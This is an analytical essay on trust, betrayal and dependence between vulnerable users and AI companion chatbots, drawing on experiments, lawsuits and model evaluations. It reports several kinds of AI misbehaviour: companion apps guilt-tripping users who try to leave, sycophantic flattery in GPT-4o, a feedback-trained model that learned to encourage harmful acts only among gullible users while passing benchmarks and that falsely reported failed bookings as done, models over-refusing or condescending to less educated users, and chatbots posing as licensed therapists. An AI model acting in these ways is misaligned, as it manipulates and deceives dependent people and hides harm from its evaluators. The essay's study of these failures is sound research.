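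Lange does not claim that a chatbot betrays anyone, and it is not clear that the provider always does either. On O'Neil's account, the provider can betray only a user who trusts it. A provider that sells the private messages of a user who trusted it to keep them secret plainly betrays that user. But if a user has never thought about the company and it changes her companion's personality, it may wrong her without betraying her trust. She would be rather like the client in case C, who depends on a carer she doesn't trust.

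Her dependence may matter more than her trust here. Doctors usually treat patients who were already ill, but Lange argues that providers of AI companions help create the vulnerability they then control. Frida did the same to Ruth. The comparison is imperfect because many users were already lonely, and a chatbot may make some of them less lonely.

### Experiments with human and machine partners

Whether an AI system can betray someone is a separate question from whether people fear that it will. Koehler and Gershoff's airbag study suggested that people can react to an object as if it might betray them. Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025), in *Till Tech Do Us Part*, tested whether people react this way to financial algorithms. In a simulated market, the risk of betrayal made people less willing to use a human adviser, which reduced their earnings by about 20 percent. The same risk had no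 such effect when the adviser was an algorithm.

*A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023), a dissertation containing an earlier version of the research, describes the experiment in more detail. The 275 participants, recruited online, played 40 rounds. In each round they could decide for themselves how much to invest in a risky asset or use an adviser. Some had a human adviser and others an algorithm, but the same program generated the advice for both. The researchers warned some participants of a slight chance that the adviser would make a self-interested decision, and others of a slight chance of an accidental error.

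The warning about self-interest reduced use of the human adviser by about 16 percent. The warning about error had almost no effect, so participants were probably not just worried about losing money. The warning about self-interest had no significant effect on use of the algorithm. Calculated from the reported p-values, the difference between the human and algorithm results is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

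The evidence on earnings is less certain. Participants who faced possible betrayal by a human adviser lost $2.15 on average, but the p-value was 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a second experiment, with students, the loss was $2.13 and clearly significant, but the 12 percent fall in use of the adviser was not significant (p = 0.09). Together, the two experiments are fairly persuasive because their results are similar.

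A more serious problem is that participants may have found the warning about the algorithm less believable, because a human adviser could have an obvious selfish motive and an algorithm would not. Participants warned about the human adviser said they were more worried about being misled and betrayed, while those warned about the algorithm did not. They may have minded betrayal by an algorithm less, or they may have thought it could not happen.

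*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) dealt with this problem by measuring what people expected. In its trust game, the trustee was either a person or a machine that made each choice as often as people did. Participants expected the same behaviour from both but still trusted the people less. Software that classifies facial expressions detected more anger towards human trustees while participants were deciding whether to trust, so they seem to have been angry at the prospect of betrayal rather than at an actual one. However, the software can only infer anger from people's faces, and the machine was closer to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's lottery than to a chatbot.

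*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. In the study, 2,905 people played economic games for money. In some games, ChatGPT decided on behalf of a player, who still received the winnings. In the trust game, 74 percent of players trusted when another person would decide how much to return, compared with 62 percent when ChatGPT would decide. When players did not know whether ChatGPT was involved, they behaved much as they did towards people.

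The players were right to be cautious. The early version of ChatGPT in the study was often willing to trust others but returned little when others trusted it. But players got no feedback during the games, so they could not have learned this from playing.

### Expected reliability and aversion to betrayal

These results are compatible, because someone can think a machine less reliable than a person and still mind less if it fails her. Bohnet and colleagues' figures can illustrate this. Investors demanded a 40 percent chance of success from a lottery and 55 percent from a person, because they minded betrayal more than bad luck. Suppose an investor treats a machine like the lottery and believes a person would treat her fairly 60 percent of the time.

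If she expects the machine to treat her fairly as often as the person does, she will trust either one. She would refuse to trust the machine only if her estimate fell below 40 percent, and the person only if it fell below 55 percent. Delle Foglie and colleagues created roughly this situation. If she instead expects the machine to treat her fairly only 35 percent of the time, she will trust the person but not the machine, even though a betrayal by the person would upset her more.

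*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) similarly distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who simply dislike choosing them. Dvorak and colleagues found some support for the first explanation in their games, since players expected less kindness when ChatGPT was deciding. But they could not identify the cause with confidence. Players also said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT made the other player's decision, and some may still have feared being exploited by the person who received the winnings.

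### Confiding in a machine

If people mind betrayal by machines less, they may also be less guarded with them. A man who is ashamed of his drinking might tell a chatbot about it because nobody seems to be there to gossip or think less of him. But the provider may be able to read what he wrote, and could then betray him even though the chatbot could not.

This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure what people confide. Dvorak and colleagues' players were more guarded when they knew that ChatGPT was involved, and some users of companion chatbots may become so too. Lange suggests that users who recognise the provider's power may start keeping records, comparing versions and looking for alternatives, much as the client in case C might hide her bank card.

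Companion chatbots also have names and personalities, unlike the algorithm in Kormylo and colleagues' experiment. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* reports that people generally preferred investment advice from their romantic partners to advice from AI, but that giving the AI adviser a name made them less reluctant to use it. Perhaps a name also makes people more afraid that the adviser will betray them. The studies did not settle this, and their hypothetical decisions can only approximate trust that has grown over years.

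Financial games are a poor guide to emotional dependence for another reason. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* criticises trust games for reducing trust to a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs. Players know what they could lose before they decide, and they lose little by refusing. Someone who starts using a companion chatbot out of curiosity and comes to need it six months later may never have made such a decision. By then, she may find stopping as hard as the client in case C would find dismissing her carer.

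Betrayal aversion also concerns risks people have not yet taken, so it does not predict how they will feel after taking them. A man might happily let an algorithm invest his savings and still be heartbroken when his companion chatbot no longer seems to know him. Kirton's theory of attachment would explain his pain even if nobody had betrayed him.

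## Deployed chatbots: reports of broken trust among vulnerable users

When a chatbot fails someone who depends on it, the provider may have betrayed her, sold her something defective, or disappointed a hope it never encouraged. She may feel much the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whom she trusted, what that party owed her, and whether anyone there knew she was relying on the chatbot.

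### How many people confide in chatbots

Confiding in chatbots is now common. McBain and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025). About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and most of them did so at least monthly. In a survey of about 2,000 British adults by the UK government's AI Security Institute, roughly a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and about 4 percent did so every day. The companion chatbot Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

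The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the percentage of users who show certain signs of distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of these percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The third percentage can be converted the same way.

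| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the results a lot. Suppose 400,000 users discuss suicidal plans in a week, and OpenAI's software detects 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 360,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake, for a total close to 1.2 million, almost three times the true number. These error rates are invented, but they show why the published figures are only a rough guide.

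The figures also count people who show distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Many were probably unwell before they started using it. In the terms used for the four thefts, they have prior dependence. A provider that publishes such estimates can hardly claim to be unaware that it has vulnerable users.

### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, Luka, the company that runs Replika, released an update that stopped its companions from taking part in sexual role play. Lange reports that people who had talked to the same companion for months or years found it "cold" or "a different person". He also cites Hanson and Bolthouse's study of Reddit posts, in which users called the change a betrayal and saw the missing features as part of who their companions were.

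Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the same update in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who felt their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. In further studies, users said they felt closer to their companions than to their best human friends. The grief seems real, though people who post on Reddit or answer surveys about Replika are probably more attached than most users.

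The users' grief does not show that Luka betrayed them. Luka had advertised romantic conversations and charged for them, so subscribers had some claim to what they had bought, or at least to a refund. But it had not promised never to change the product, and regulators' worries about children using the app gave it a respectable reason to do so. The users' best complaint is that the change was sudden. A company that sells something like a partner knows that people will become attached, and Luka could have warned them. It later restored the old behaviour for existing users, which suggests that it had not needed to remove it overnight.

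OpenAI has faced opposite complaints about GPT-4o. In April 2025, when most people using ChatGPT used this model, an update made it praise bad ideas and endorse harmful ones. This was an extreme case of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI reversed the update within days. It later admitted that some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it had released the update because other tests looked good and users seemed to like the new version.

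A user who asked for an honest opinion and got flattery was let down. But OpenAI seems to have been careless rather than disloyal, and it acted quickly once the problem was obvious. It would have been much closer to betrayal if OpenAI had learned that the flattery was harming distressed users and kept the update because those users were spending more time on ChatGPT.

Other users had grown fond of GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that some users had built their work around it, while others were attached to it as a companion. Many resented having no choice about the change. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful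 Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

In this case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised users in August that they would get plenty of notice if the company ever retired the model. OpenAI announced the date about two weeks in advance. That may be plenty of time to switch software, but it is not much for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. On O'Neil's account, users who trusted Altman to keep his word can complain of betrayal if two weeks fell short of what he promised, but not merely because the model is gone, since he never said it would stay.

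OpenAI also had a reason to retire GPT-4o that the model's admirers might not accept. In coordinated lawsuits, people say that its agreeable manner harmed them or their relatives. If OpenAI thought the model was bad for the people most attached to it, removing it could have been an act of loyalty, like that of Hinchman's farmer, who left a promised harvest to fight off the locusts. But OpenAI would have had to act for that reason, and loyalty to dependent users would also have meant helping them through the change.

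In October 2026, Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform would close if nobody bought it. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It could not have owed users a service it could not pay for, but it could tell them early and let them keep copies of their conversations, and it did both. But as Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* points out, a downloaded transcript may not preserve the way a favourite character behaves, so even a user who saved two years of conversations could lose the companion.

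### Companions that discourage people from leaving

Replika's users lost something they wanted to keep. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and other colleagues examined the opposite problem, which is what happens when people try to end a conversation.

The researchers first had a language model pose as a user of six popular companion apps, chat briefly, and say goodbye. They collected 1,200 replies to these farewells, 200 from each app. In five of the apps, roughly 40 percent of the replies used emotional pressure. In some, the companion remarked that the user was leaving so soon, or hinted at a secret or a photograph that she would miss. In others, it implied that it would suffer without her, ignored her goodbye, or described itself taking hold of her arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companion chatbots can evidently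 work without them.

The researchers then tested the replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. After participants chatted with a companion and said goodbye, it answered with either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative replies. The manipulative replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

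In a final experiment, people who recognized the manipulation were more inclined to give up the app, especially when the companion had seemed needy or controlling. Such an app fails Baier's test because it keeps people by relying on feelings such as guilt about abandoning software, and those feelings weaken once people notice what the app is doing.

The study provides less evidence about vulnerable users. Its participants came from the general population and had only just met the companion, and staying for a few more messages did them little harm. A lonely man who has used an app for a year might be much more susceptible, or he might have learned to ignore such remarks. If he is more susceptible, the replies take advantage of the loneliness that brought him to the app, which is exploitation on Allen Wood's account even if each conversation lasts only ten minutes longer.

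It is also unclear whether anyone intended the chatbots to plead with users. A company could instruct its chatbot to do so, but a chatbot could also learn to plead from fiction or from training that rewards long conversations. If nobody at the company had noticed, the pleading was a defect. After the study appeared, it became harder to believe that a company hadn't noticed. A provider that knows about the replies, measures the additional use and leaves the replies unchanged has chosen to benefit from its users' attachment. Users who trusted it to treat them decently could then reasonably say that it had betrayed them.

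### Failures to protect young users

The most serious allegations concern young people who died. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) identifies the first prominent case as that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a television character and had withdrawn from his family. She also alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports her further allegation that the chatbot had presented itself as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover.

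Character.AI argued that free speech rights protected it, but the court let the case continue. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle this case and four others. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that the agreement was "in principle", with undisclosed terms, and still needed court approval. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and it means that no jury will decide whether Garcia's allegations were true.

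Matt and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that any part ChatGPT may have played was due to Adam's misuse of it, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

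Hindustan Times still listed the Raines' case among the lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2026, and there are now many others. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI has meanwhile introduced new safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes plans to pass conversations that show acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently, and to let users name trusted contacts.

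These lawsuits are mostly about negligence and defective products, so the families do not have to prove that anyone betrayed their children's trust. The hardest part of deciding whether anyone did is establishing what the companies knew. Both boys seem to have confided in the chatbot rather than in the company. A teenager who has never thought about OpenAI does not trust it in O'Neil's sense, although his parents may trust it not to supply something dangerous. By the families' accounts, the boys were very dependent, which would give the companies a strong duty under Goodin's principle whether or not anybody trusted them.

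Suppose a chatbot responds well to signs of distress in short conversations but badly after several hours. If nobody at the company has discovered this, the product is defective, and the company may have been negligent in not testing it. If the staff know, are working on a fix and have told the public, they have still let down the people it harms, but they have been open about it. If they know and keep quiet because fixing it would reduce use, they betray everyone who trusts them to make the product safe. The harm to a user could be the same in all three cases. The company's internal records would be needed to establish which one occurred, and those records seldom become public when a lawsuit settles early.

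Impersonating a professional is different because the message invites unearned trust. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and gave a false licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. American judges can increase the sentence of a person who only pretends to hold a position of trust. It would be odd to judge a company less harshly if it knowingly let its software do the same to people looking for a doctor. Here too, though, it is unclear whether Character.AI knew, since its users create many of the characters.

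### Passing on what people confided

The clearest betrayal in this area involved Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose trained volunteers, not chatbots, exchange text messages with people in distress. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a company it had helped found and partly owned. Loris used the data to develop customer service software. The charity replied that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the arrangement. Within days it stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data it had received.

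The people who sent those messages trusted the charity to help them and to use what they said only for that purpose. Many were in no condition to read terms of service. The charity's leaders knew all this and made the arrangement deliberately, so it was not a defect. They could say that they hoped Loris would earn money for the helpline, and there is no public evidence that anyone was identified. But that makes the case like that of the carer who borrows $20,000 and returns it before her client notices. If betrayal is wrong even when it does no damage, the charity wronged the people who texted it, though it probably did not harm them.

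A much larger dispute began when Character.AI went bankrupt. The assets for sale included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to users who had registered as minors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that users had treated the chatbots as friends, therapists and doctors and had written about eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The records also include the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

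According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, will continue to run the platform and will receive the conversations so that users can keep their characters. The company says this is not a sale of data to a data buyer. The accounts and data of users under 18 are excluded. The states had complained that the buyer's owner was unknown, but its backer has since turned out to be the investment firm Octave. The sale still needed a judge's approval at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

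Whether the sale would betray anyone depends partly on what the company had promised. CBS News notes that the company's privacy policy allowed it to disclose transcripts in a sale of the business. But according to a lawyer Giella quotes, the attorneys general say the sale conflicts with the company's statements that it would not sell users' personal information. Almost nobody reads the policy, and a user who had read only those statements would have good reason to feel betrayed.

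Character.AI cannot easily honor the trust of all its users when it transfers their conversations to a new owner. Someone who loves her companion wants her conversations transferred, because the companion will not seem to know her without them, while someone who once told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and never came back wants his deleted. Moving every adult account serves the first user at the expense of the second. The company could avoid much of the problem by asking people's permission before moving their conversations, and by deleting the conversations of anyone who did not answer, although the platform would then be worth less to a buyer. It told users in October that they could delete their accounts, but a person who stopped using the app two years ago may never have seen the announcement.

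### Users who benefit

There is reasonable evidence that chatbots help some people, though newspapers have less reason to report these cases. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos did. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each session, and feeling heard seems to have been the main reason.

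Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This evidence is weak because nobody can say what those 30 would have done otherwise, and the survey could not include users who had died by suicide. But the reported cases of harm have similar weaknesses, so it would be unfair to believe them and dismiss the survey.

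The strongest evidence comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Depression symptoms fell by about half among users, considerably more than in the waiting group. However, staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which is not true of most chatbots that people confide in.

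In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. More than 90 percent of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked chatbots for advice found it helpful, but people tend to like advice that flatters them, so these ratings are not conclusive evidence that the advice helped.

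These benefits make providers' duties stronger, because the more a companion chatbot helps someone, the more that person loses when it changes. A woman who relies on hers to get through the week may also have stopped looking for help elsewhere because the chatbot was helping.

### Why the cases cannot show rates or causes

Lawyers and journalists look for the worst cases, and a complaint quotes the messages that support it. So if the allegations are true, the cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. Failures could also be more common than the public record suggests, because many families never see the conversations, and a user who depends on her companion chatbot has the same reason to overlook its faults as the victims Freyd described had to overlook abuse.

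It is also hard to tell from a single case what caused a death. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have talked to it about how they felt. A better answer might have prevented some deaths among users, and others might not have happened without a harmful answer, but we could not learn how many just by finding conversations about suicide in the records of people who died.

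Providers often release an update to some users before others. If they choose the first group at random, they can learn more by comparing how many people in each group show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose each group has 10 million people, of whom 0.15 percent, or about 15,000, would normally show such signs in a week. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 170, so the provider could detect a change of roughly 3 percent in that number in a single week. It would also need to check that the update had not just changed how people wrote about their distress, perhaps by having clinicians read a sample of conversations without knowing which version produced them.

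## Model tests: how AI systems treat vulnerable users

Only a provider can compare how two versions of its chatbot affect real users. Other researchers mostly test models on simulated people, which lets them keep a conversation the same and change only who the user appears to be. Some have also trained models themselves, to find out how a chatbot might come to mistreat vulnerable people without anyone intending it.

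### Training on approval

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can train models on these ratings. This training makes models produce more of the kinds of replies that users rated highly, regardless of why users liked them.

Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot and rate its replies from 0 to 1. Of these, 980 give honest replies an average of 0.80. The other 20 are lonely people who are trying to stop drinking. They give 0.5 to an honest reply and 1.0 to one that says a drink would do them good. If the chatbot is honest with everyone, average approval is

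(980 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.794.

If it learns to spot the 20 and tells them what they want to hear, average approval is

(980 × 0.80 + 20 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.804.

The other 980 users still get honest replies, so they don't notice anything. The company sees slightly happier users, but all 20 vulnerable people are worse off.

Recommending a drink to everybody would lower average approval to 0.608 if the 980 users who aren't vulnerable rated such replies only 0.60. Their low ratings therefore protect them from this advice, but not the 20 vulnerable users. The chatbot also doesn't need to identify vulnerable users very accurately. Each one it encourages adds 0.5 to total approval, while each other user it encourages by mistake subtracts only 0.2. If it encouraged all 20, it would still gain approval after mistaking 49 other people for vulnerable users.

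Nobody at the company needs to know any of this, so the 20 users can come to harm without anyone betraying them.

### A model that learned to pick out 2 percent of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback can teach a model to encourage harmful behavior, at least with simulated users. The researchers took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

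The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement. The background information hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others could make their own decisions. The model learned to encourage the 2 percent and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the background did not describe anyone as gullible.

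On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, this model scored about the same as before the training, presumably because the benchmarks lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies.

The obvious remedies also worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in one setting it made the problem harder to see. A chatbot that had to book tickets with a faulty tool learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of booking when trained with it.

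Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users would reward harmful encouragement, so their experiment cannot show how many real people would. The flattering GPT-4o update is some evidence that real users' approval can be a bad guide. The experiment also cannot separate trust from dependence, since a user who depends too much on a chatbot therapist probably also trusts it.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly with real users, which would be hard to do ethically, but later research has tested parts of the problem. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone. The paper concerns attackers, but it supports the assumption that a few people's ratings can change a model.

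*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India made decisions about public policy, money and health. The researchers measured separately how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether those tactics changed what people believed or did. Both measures matter for vulnerable users, because a model might use the same tactics on everyone but sway only some people.

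### Worse answers for less educated users

A chatbot can also fail vulnerable people by giving them worse information than it gives others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the person asking. One experiment used biographies of an American and an Iranian, each in two versions that differed only in education. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly.

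| Model | No biography | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, was less accurate when the user had less education, by 2.4 percentage points for the American and 25.5 for the Iranian. If the effects of nationality and education had simply added together, the model would have answered about 92 percent of the less educated Iranian's questions correctly instead of 69 percent. Trust and dependence might interact in the same way in the four thefts.

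The other models do not show this pattern. GPT-4 did equally well for everyone on these questions. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models did worse for less educated users in the main experiment, but Llama 3 did better for some of these users in another experiment.

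Claude also refused to answer 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, though it gave everyone else the right answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest training on approval as one explanation. People who know little about a subject may give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model may learn to give them less accurate answers.

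These results come from models released by 2024, and some of the biographies are caricatures. One begins with a man from a small Texas town apologising for his "schoolin'". Few people introduce themselves like that before asking a science question, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have gathered much the same information about them.

Later studies have tried more natural cues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who stated their identity with users who only wrote in a dialect, in over 24,000 replies from two small models. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. They almost never refused requests in African American English or Singaporean English, but their replies were more negative, especially about politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect themselves, so real speakers might get different results. Still,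 a model can apparently be too guarded when users state their identity and not guarded enough when only their dialect suggests it.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality and tested 34 models on a sample of 5,000. They scored each request from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency, such as organisation and spelling. Each additional point on any aspect they analysed was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality on a five-point scale. A request that scored 4 instead of 1 on the most influential aspect could therefore gain about 0.42 points, twice the gain of about 0.21 associated with a tenfold increase in model size.

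Part of this difference may be nobody's fault. How fully the writer had developed her ideas was one of the most influential aspects, and anyone would find a vague request harder to answer well. But someone who asks a chatbot for help because she writes poor English will get less help because of it.

### Long conversations with simulated teenagers

A single question reveals little about how a chatbot treats someone in crisis, because the person may mention the danger late or refuse help. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 basic scenarios and 22 safety criteria.

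The researchers ran each conversation to a point where the teenager had a choice, such as accepting or rejecting advice to talk to a parent. They then copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. Any later difference between the copies should therefore be due to that response or to randomness in the models' replies.

They also ran the conversations with and without instructions that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence.

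| Criteria | Failures without the instructions | Failures with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instructions mentioned emotional dependence and worked well against it. They did not improve how chatbots handled indirect signs of suicide risk, which a chatbot has to notice before it can respond. A provider that only added such instructions could report a large improvement while its chatbot missed as many suicidal teenagers as before.

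The chatbots also failed more often when teenagers persisted. Without the instructions, failures involving diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when a teenager pushed back against a refusal, and more than 80 percent of the chatbots got worse. When a teenager turned down outside help, and so had nobody else they were willing to ask, more than 90 percent of the chatbots failed more often on emotional dependence.

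### Conversations about delusions

Other tests simulate users with delusions, such as believing that strangers are sending them coded messages. A chatbot that agrees with everything might strengthen such a belief over many replies, even if no single reply looks very bad.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a test with 16 cases of 12 turns each. It separately scores whether a chatbot confirms a user's delusion, helps the user do something harmful, and suggests getting help. Separate scores are useful because a chatbot could refuse to help a man confront his neighbours but still agree that they are spying on him. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 16-turn conversations with 30 simulated users and compares how chatbots respond to distressed users with and without delusions, so researchers can check whether a chatbot overlooks a user's distress because the user is delusional.

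*SimAI* (2026) reports on long conversations between 42 simulated users and three models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and then OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o is more than a year older than the other two, so this ranking may reflect progress between generations more than differences between the companies.

### When the evaluator knows the user's circumstances

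The tests so far mostly check whether a reply would be acceptable for a certain kind of user. But the same reply can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Advice to lose weight by skipping breakfast is harmless to most adults but could hospitalize someone who takes insulin.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money that revealed nothing about the user. Another model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for one with a specific profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, some of which described users with several serious problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

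Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which counts as safe. For users with few problems, they scored 5 or 6. For the most vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question, in case the models had done poorly only because they lacked this information. They chose either the facts that people said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals thought most relevant to safety. Neither set closed the gap. The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers did not formally check the grading model against people, and it might give lower scores whenever a user's misfortunes are mentioned.

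*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight models that accept images as well as text. All of them gave safer replies when told about the user's background, but none could reliably work out a hidden vulnerability for itself, so asking the user a question or two might have helped.

But telling a chatbot more about a user also has risks. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that some models gave worse answers after reading a user's biography, and in the experiment with simulated ratings the model used personal background to choose which users to target. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models that adapt to individuals, but warns that a model that knows a user's emotional weaknesses could use them to manipulate her. Researchers should therefore test each model both with and without the user's background.

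### What evaluations should measure

In the example of the 1,000 users, average approval rose while every vulnerable person became worse off. An evaluation should therefore report results separately for each vulnerable group. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with these users, too few for a precise estimate. If the chatbot failed in 30 percent of those 20, the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Sampling 1,000 conversations from that group alone would reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points. Researchers who compare many groups should also retest the worst one with new conversations, because one group will usually look bad by chance.

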